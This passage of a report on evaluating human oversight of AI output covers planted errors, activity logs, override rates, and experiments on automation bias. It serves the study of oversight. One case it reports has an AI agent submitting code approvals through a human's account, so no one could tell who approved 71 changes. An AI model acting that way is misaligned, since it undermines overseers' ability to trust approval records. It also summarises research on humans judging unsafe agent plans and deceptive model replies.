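Companies that pay people online to label data, for example by saying what is in a picture, often mix in questions whose answers they already know. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a paper on extracting knowledge from online data, describes a typical arrangement. Workers first pass a quiz of known questions. Each batch of work after that contains one known question, and a worker who gets it wrong loses the pay for the whole batch. The paper recommends that 10–20% of the questions be tests. Its test questions include both "yes" and "no" answers so that nobody can pass by always giving the same one.

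Golden questions mainly filter out careless work, but they have to meet the same standards as planted errors. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) argues that the answers must be certain, since a careful worker may give a wrong answer to a debatable question. The questions should also match the ordinary ones in format and mix of content. The paper recommends using from a few tens to a hundred, partly because workers can game a small set.

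Workers look for ways to recognise the tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites research in which workers flagged test questions that came up repeatedly. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) tested 26 people whose earlier answers had looked suspicious, and concluded that information stored in a video file should give no clue to the expected answer. With new test questions, the researchers rejected 38.8% of submissions. The people who passed answered a second, hidden set of test questions correctly 97.5% of the time.

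The same thing could happen with briefs. If the file history shows that the head of quality edited a brief last night, an analyst has good reason to read it carefully. Planted briefs should arrive through the normal system, with ordinary names and dates, and the firm should use each one only once per team.

### Errors that almost never occur

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

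Any test in which half of the briefs are wrong can overstate how well analysts catch errors at work. An analyst might catch 93% of the errors in the test but far fewer at work, where perhaps one brief in a hundred is wrong.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. On average, people became much less willing to report a target, moving the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things, which is the distance between the two curves, did not change reliably. The threshold shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. The average shift may be somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

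So a d′ from a test with many errors should hold up fairly well when errors are rare, but the hit rate won't. All of these experiments involved searching images, though, and reading a brief may be different. The firm should estimate d′ from a test with many errors, then estimate the everyday hit rate by planting errors at close to the natural rate. The second estimate is slow to get, because planting a hundred errors at a rate of one per hundred briefs requires 10,000 briefs.

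Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can itself improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters that seldom appeared. In one experiment, adding trials that always contained a target raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. Further tests suggested that the students improved because they expected more targets, not because of feedback alone. A firm that stops planting errors may therefore catch a smaller share of real errors than its tests indicated. It is safer to keep planting a few indefinitely, as airports do.

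When all the added trials contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Analysts who see only planted revenue errors may likewise get better only at checking revenue, so the firm should vary the errors it plants and include omissions. Planting errors may not be the best way to improve detection. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

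### Testing people without losing their trust

Analysts who discover that their firm has secretly given them false figures may reasonably feel that it set a trap for them. They may start looking for signs of a test instead of errors, or stop reporting doubts in case these count as false alarms. Colleagues may also warn each other about briefs with planted errors, which would make the test results unreliable and damage morale.

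Most of the secrecy is unnecessary. Airport officers know that their machines insert false threats, but not when. A firm can tell its analysts that it plants errors, roughly how often, and who sees the results, and can reveal each planted error soon after the analyst's decision. Announcing the programme may make everyone a little more careful, which makes the measurement less accurate but hardly harms the clients. Where even this limited secrecy would do too much harm, a firm can use the open approach described in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing*, in which workers can see which questions are tests. That approach doesn't show what people do when they think nobody is checking.

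How an organisation responds to a bad result probably matters more than whether it keeps the test secret. If the pass mark is seven out of ten planted errors, an analyst who normally catches 80% of errors will fail about 12% of the time by chance. Disciplining someone for that result would be unfair, and the other analysts would know it. A second test or some coaching is a better first response.

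The firm also has to keep planted errors from reaching clients. Someone other than the analyst should keep a list of the altered briefs, and the system should hold each one back until that person restores the correct figure.

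## Activity records and body signals as evidence of attention

Tests with planted errors can take months to produce reliable results, but the firm's software already records much of what its analysts do. The log for one brief might show that an analyst opened the draft at 9:02, opened the filing at 9:04, changed a sentence at 9:07 and approved the brief at 9:08. A manager can collect this information for every brief at almost no cost, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave the same record.

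| What the log shows | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on a brief | The analyst knows the company's filings and went straight to the right lines | The analyst skimmed the draft |
| No rejections this month | Every draft was sound | The analyst approves everything |
| No filing opened | The analyst used a printed copy | The analyst compared nothing |
| Ten test runs on a piece of code | The reviewer tested ten different risks | The reviewer reran one example ten times |
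| Many edits | The reviewer corrected errors | The reviewer polished the wording and left the errors |

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. None of these records measures quality.

### Approvals and overrides

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer rejects or reverses. Suppose an analyst rejects two briefs in every hundred. If only two were faulty, the analyst may have caught every error. If twenty were faulty, at least eighteen have gone to clients. The rate mixes three quantities:

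override rate = error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

A manager can't work out the analyst's hit rate from the log alone. The calculation also needs the AI's error rate and the analyst's false-alarm rate. To find these, the manager has to have someone else thoroughly check a sample of the briefs, or plant errors in some.

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. The figure alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to disagree with it about some things.

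Anthropic got better evidence from a test in which it knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated replacement for these requests.

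Frequent overrides may not mean good oversight either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases and looking at rejection rates alongside the reasons for rejection and the time spent. In *Human review*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to log each override with its reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would also require reasons for agreeing with the AI, and would have someone audit a sample of the agreements. This is useful because a missed error will normally be among the outputs the reviewer approved.

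An overall rate can also hide differences between cases. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A log would show a person deciding every case, but the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated because the manager rubber-stamped the score.

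The approval may not come from a person. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined the records of a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. For two weeks in October 2026, every change to the main code needed approval from an account other than its author's. All 263 changes, excluding routine updates by a bot, had this approval. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which, so nobody can tell how many a person made.

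The records also left out the conditions attached to approvals. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The system logged both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and accepting approvals only from accounts that no agent can use.

### Time, comments and edits

Approval time is most useful for ruling out a proper check. Nobody can compare nine figures with a filing in 40 seconds, so a 40-second approval is good evidence that the analyst didn't compare them. A 30-minute approval is much weaker evidence that the analyst checked them properly, because the brief may have been open during a phone call.

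A record of which sources an analyst opened works similarly. An analyst who never consulted the filing in any form cannot have verified the revenue figure against it. But the log won't show whether an analyst who did consult it read the wrong column.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged how 55 programming students responded to suggestions from an AI coding tool. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as one that made a counter go down when it should go up. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was only −.26, which could be chance in a group this small. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a quick response may come from a novice who hasn't thought about the suggestion or an expert who recognises a bad one at once.

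The share of suggestions that students accepted by pressing the Tab key predicted failure much better, with a correlation of .73. Part of this correlation comes from how failure was defined. Accepting a wrong suggestion counted as failing, so a student who accepted everything would fail every time. Students who ran their code more often tended to spend less time looking at suggestions (−.47). Some may have accepted the code quickly and relied on running it to reveal problems.

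Times are even harder to compare when the work differs. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 code reviewers ranked eight activities by how much of their review time each took. The order changed when AI had written the code, and writing feedback, for example, ranked lower.

That makes a seemingly alarming trend in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) harder to interpret. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of code changes. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

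Reviewers may have stopped reading closely, or the AI reviewers that the company had also introduced may have made the comments that people would otherwise have written. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a collapse in quality, though this measure doesn't capture errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Logs also leave out work done elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects accepting all their AI agents' changes without any recorded review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Its data can't show how thorough the new reviews were, or whether people had previously reviewed changes outside the platform. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work, so the final click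 is only a small part of their oversight.

Edits seem more informative because the reviewer has changed something, but reviewers edit for many reasons besides correcting errors. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used AI to draft notes from conversations with patients. Seventeen described correcting inaccuracies, while 26 described making notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five mentioned editing for billing or legal reasons, for example by writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus".

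In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note to 248 AI-drafted notes and deleted a median of zero. The drafts may have been accurate but incomplete, or the doctors may have left in statements they should have removed.

Reviewers can also edit a faulty draft without fixing the fault. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them containing errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to the medical information service epocrates. That is seven to nine doctors out of 20, but 13 to 15 failed to deal with the errors adequately, so several must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in it.

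Health workers who don't use an AI draft haven't necessarily rejected it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used AI drafts 19.4% of the time, but the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

### The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared many of these records with people's success at catching errors. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described long sessions made up mostly of replies like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Another did not notice that they had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

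The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic skills in the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement but passed the automated checker that participants had to run. In the last two the code failed the checker, and a comment explained why. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds and saw their results between rounds. The instructions warned them that code could pass the checker without meeting every requirement.

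Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to find or assess evidence, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests of their own. Effective oversight means that they found and fixed the defect. An activity log records only behavioural oversight, but employers mostly care about effective oversight.

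Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51.4% in the second (18 of 35, because one task had no usable result). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5.

Thoroughness ratings were more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than people who gave themselves low ones. A manager could therefore learn more from comparing one analyst's ratings across several briefs than from comparing two analysts' ratings.

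### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced what participants did in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks.

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checker | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
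| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing one charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Participants had to think of that test or spot the mistake in the code.

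These counts show that the amount of activity reveals little about the quality of a review. Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, including 37 of the 43 where they failed to resolve the defect. A manager who accepted any extra check as evidence of a proper review would have been wrong in more than half of those 65 tasks.

Counting extra checks would also not have revealed the improvement in the second round. Participants made extra checks in about 92% of first-round tasks and 91% of second-round tasks, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 30.6% to 54.3%. They may have learned to choose better tests. They had also just seen their first-round results, and one participant said that failing a task had suggested there "might be a trap". An analyst who is told about a missed error may similarly check more carefully the next day.

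### Time, pauses, eyes and heart

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This was one of the clearest differences in the study, but it doesn't show that spending longer led them to find the defect. Some of the extra five minutes probably went to fixing the defect and testing the fix, and the study's totals don't separate that time from the time spent searching.

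Tasks also differed too much for a fixed minimum time to work. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task and resolved 75% of its defects. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about merging overlapping gym classes and resolved only 8%. A seven-minute minimum would have flagged the average attempt at the refund task and passed the average attempt at the gym class task.

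When participants resolved a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 42.5% when they missed it. They may have been reading, rereading the requirements or thinking, though some pauses could have come after they found the defect. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes. Monitoring software that treats time without typing as idleness could therefore give its worst scores to people who are checking properly.

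Smart glasses tracked where participants looked. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed the other, their eyes settled on more points per minute during the task they resolved. After the researchers adjusted for time on task and other factors, the relationship was too uncertain to use.

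The glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to analyse. Heart and breathing measures from a watch didn't differ reliably between resolved and missed defects, or even between correct and faulty code. Signs of physical arousal declined over the session, which may only mean that people were getting used to the laboratory.

Programming skill predicted who would resolve silent defects better than any of these body signals did. Beginners resolved 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a firm's heaviest AI users may not be its best reviewers.

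A recent failure may also have made people more alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, an analyst's alertness may fade after a single sound brief.

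The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said the low stakes made extra effort seem unnecessary. Wearing a camera, on the other hand, could have made participants try harder. The percentages may not carry over to an office, but people there can probably also be active without checking the right thing, because that problem doesn't depend on the tasks being short or artificial.

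### When staff are judged by the record

Even if longer reviews do catch more errors, that relationship can disappear once time becomes a target. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had no reason to make a task last longer, so extra minutes usually meant extra work of some kind. If the analyst's firm required 20 minutes per brief, a busy analyst could skim one and leave it open while answering email. The log would then show 20 minutes for both careful and careless reviews.

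The other records are just as easy to fake. An analyst who must open every filing can do so without reading it, and one who must reject 5% of briefs can send a few back over minor punctuation errors. Productivity targets, by contrast, discourage people from rejecting the AI's work at all, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the AI should not hurt anyone's career when an employer measures throughput.

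Targets don't always lead to gaming. The company that He and colleagues studied had told its developers to double the number of code changes they completed. The researchers checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. The extra changes were not concentrated in routine work, and additional working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. However, the target took no account of review, so the company could meet it while people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. A completed piece of software is also much harder to fake than 20 minutes at a screen.

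He and colleagues' approach is still useful for review records. If time per brief rises after a firm introduces a minimum, the firm can check whether analysts also consult more of the relevant pages and catch more planted errors. If neither changes, the extra time is probably weak evidence of attention. Using these measures to choose which briefs a second person should examine is safer than using them in pay and appraisal. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information, a test that is harder to pass just by clicking.

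### Privacy and trust

Recording people's bodies is the most intrusive of these methods and has the least evidence behind it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore glasses that filmed what was in front of them, while a watch tracked their heart and breathing and software captured their screens and keystrokes. They had consented and were paid, whereas an analyst who needs the job is less free to refuse. The glasses could also film colleagues and client documents, and heart data might reveal a medical problem the analyst has not disclosed.

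Dissanayake and colleagues think future systems would need to learn each person's normal signals, because people differ so much. Employers would then have to collect even more body data before finding out whether the system worked, and on present evidence they have no good reason to start.

Ordinary activity logs are less invasive than recording body signals, but they can still discourage good checking. An analyst who knows that software counts idle minutes may stop printing filings or asking a colleague about an odd figure. Monitoring staff secretly could make this worse if they found out. Hutchison and colleagues did not warn students about the misleading suggestions, because a warning would have defeated the study's purpose, but the deception had been approved by an independent ethics board, which few firms have.

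As with planted errors, a firm can reduce the harm by being open about what it does. It can also delete individual records after a short period and ask for an explanation before drawing conclusions. Workload is a good place to start. The ICO expects employers to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. A daily count of approvals can show, without monitoring anyone's attention, that a quota leaves no time for full checks.

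## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Experiments can test whether seeing an AI's answer makes people more likely to miss its mistakes, which activity records can't show. Researchers give some people the AI's answer, have others work without it, and compare how often each group is right. The comparison can mislead if they count all the answers together.

Suppose the firm asks its analysts 100 yes/no questions about company filings, such as whether a margin rose over the year. An AI model gets 80 of them right. One group of analysts works alone, and another sees the model's answers.

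| | Correct where the AI was right (of 80) | Correct where the AI was wrong (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Analysts who see the AI's answers | 72 | 4 | 76 |

Both groups score 76%, but the AI changed which questions the second group got right. That group gained eight correct answers by following good advice and lost eight by following bad advice. On the 20 questions where the AI was wrong, the second group got four right, while the first group got 12. That difference should matter much more than the total to a firm that employs analysts to catch the AI's errors.

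People can handle a larger share of AI advice correctly while catching fewer of the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of displaying advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With a richer one, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. The share of advice they handled correctly still rose from about 62% to 67%, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

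### Nearly 4,000 safety questions

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) split their results this way for tasks that matter to the safe oversight of AI. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited and paid through the research website Prolific. The items included plans that an AI agent might carry out unsafely, conversations in which a model might be lying, and questions of fact. At least three people answered each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

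In one condition, people worked without assistance. In a second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence, hoping that people would weigh the alternatives instead of deferring to the first one. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

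| Committee accuracy | All items | Items Sonnet got wrong | Items Gemini got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 62.5% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Committees without assistance got about 500 of these right, while committees that saw Sonnet's candidates got about 280 right. Overall accuracy hardly changed because assisted committees did better on items the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. This is a bad trade-off for oversight because assisted committees let through more of the detailed plans that were unsafe. Their accuracy on those plans was 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's questions, down from 89.7% without assistance.

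Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons and don't claim that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so one group may have been more careful. "Wrong" also refers to the model's answer when tested alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. For two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when assisting. One was a set of factual questions on which accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates. Some of that difference may be due to poor candidates rather than to people trusting them too much.

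When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the lying dataset and 16% on a dataset about which conversational replies people prefer. Picking at random from three candidates would have done better. Presumably the answer Sonnet ranked first also looked most plausible to the people.

### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

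A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of cause because it assigns the bad advice at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

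Physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a scale covering the diagnoses they considered, their evidence and their next steps. Those given some faulty recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis physicians ranked first, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups had sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the faulty recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The drop was therefore probably larger among physicians who read the faulty advice.

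The trial is small, and half of the cases had faulty advice, which is much more than a hospital would tolerate. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped. It also can't show whether partly faulty advice is worse than none, because no group worked unaided.

The finding fits a long line of research on older decision aids. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. In another, wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a survey experiment with 572 American clinicians in 2022 and early 2023,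 in which advice from systematically biased AI made diagnoses less accurate.

Physicians also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have ignored much of its good advice. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would have led them to ignore even more of it.

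### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a team that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together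 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why people improved the results so much with birds and worsened them with hotel reviews. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not reliably change the combined performance. The meta-analysis pooled overall performance, so it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors people caught. Two experiments with the same overall result could differ a lot in that respect, as the analysts' 76% illustrates.

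### When expertise protects

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the classic experiment on experience and wrong advice, by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

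| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions the three groups were nearly equal, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on sound advice would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced ones. With wrong suggestions the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong. (Part of the gap between the columns may come from the help that right suggestions gave.)

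Experience helped in a smaller study too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiologists in training on written breast-imaging cases. Those at the higher level of training had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias that the others had. With so few participants, that figure is very uncertain.

Experts seem to resist AI errors partly because they are harder to persuade of anything. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed two studies in which people made 24 judgements, saw AI advice after each and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong on five of the 24. On those five, the accuracy of 244 people without expertise in art fell from 51.2% to 34.0% after they saw the advice. The accuracy of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology fell less, from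 51.0% to 43.9%.

The dermatology group kept about 85% of their correct first answers when the AI disagreed, compared with 67% for the art group. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art group. The tasks were different, so Liu treats the comparison as descriptive. Still, it's a warning to employers that a senior reviewer who resists bad advice may also be rejecting the AI's good corrections.

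For expertise to help, the expert may also need to know the answer already. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisors were usually as effective when they argued for false claims as when they argued for true ones. They were more effective with true claims only when people could discuss the claim with them and were already confident of the right answer. A senior analyst will be confident about which column holds the quarterly revenue, but perhaps not about whether a company should have recognised that revenue this year.

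Heart surgeons had similar trouble with hard cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex surgical scenarios. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so they had at first accepted plausible but wrong reasoning more often than they had rejected sound reasoning.

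*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* concludes from earlier studies of doctors reading scans that novices have the most to lose from wrong advice but also tend to gain the most from right advice. A firm can therefore easily misjudge its junior analysts. After it introduces an AI tool, their average scores may improve more than anyone else's while they remain the worst at catching the tool's errors.

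### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer who is nearly as accurate as the AI still can't catch its errors if both get the same cases wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a language model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases unaided, the model would diagnose the same cases, and assessors would score both against known answers. The counts below are based on the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases.

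| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model makes 75 errors, and the clinician gets 60 of those cases right, so the clinician could in principle correct four-fifths of the model's errors. If the clinician still made 95 errors, but these included all 75 of the model's, the clinician would be just as accurate as before but unable to correct any of the model's errors.

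If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the clinician and the model would both be wrong on about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5% × 1,000). In the example, both are wrong on 15, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. But at these error rates, even a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few organisations have 20,000 cases with known answers, though a smaller audit can still reveal a very large overlap.

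Some overlap in errors is unavoidable because certain cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that lesions radiologists find difficult on mammograms are also difficult for AI. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, presumably because some inputs were harder to handle.

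The results from Shi and colleagues suggest how much of the overlap between human and AI errors comes from difficult items and how much might come from the AI's influence. Committees without assistance were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. The two figures would have been the same if the committees' errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's. The committees hadn't seen Sonnet's answers, so most of the gap must come from items that were hard for both. People who saw Sonnet's candidates were right on only 20.6% of the items it got wrong. This lower figure is what one would expect if the advice pulled them towards Sonnet's mistakes, though the groups may also have differed in other ways.

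Despite this overlap, people and models made usefully different mistakes. Unassisted committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, and Sonnet was right where they were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. People's errors also correlated less with either model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so on these tasks a human reviewer could add more than a second AI model.

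The hard part is knowing whether to believe the human or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Remedies and what they cost

To preserve reviewers' independence, Amoei and colleagues recommend having them record a judgement before they see the AI's. They also cite a trial showing why the AI shouldn't see the reviewer's answer first either. In 58 sampled cases, a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first.

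People can abandon an answer after seeing AI advice, even if they wrote it down first. Everyone in the art study answered before seeing the AI's advice, and their accuracy on the misleading items still fell by 17 points. The "hybrid confirmation tree", a stricter procedure tested by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond AI advice*, never shows people the advice. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

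Berger, Analytis and colleagues calculated from more than 41,000 recorded judgements in ten datasets that the procedure would have been right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice. The gain was about eight points when the first person was a weak performer and two when they were a strong one. The procedure needs a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, and the AI saves the first person no time because they have to do the whole task.

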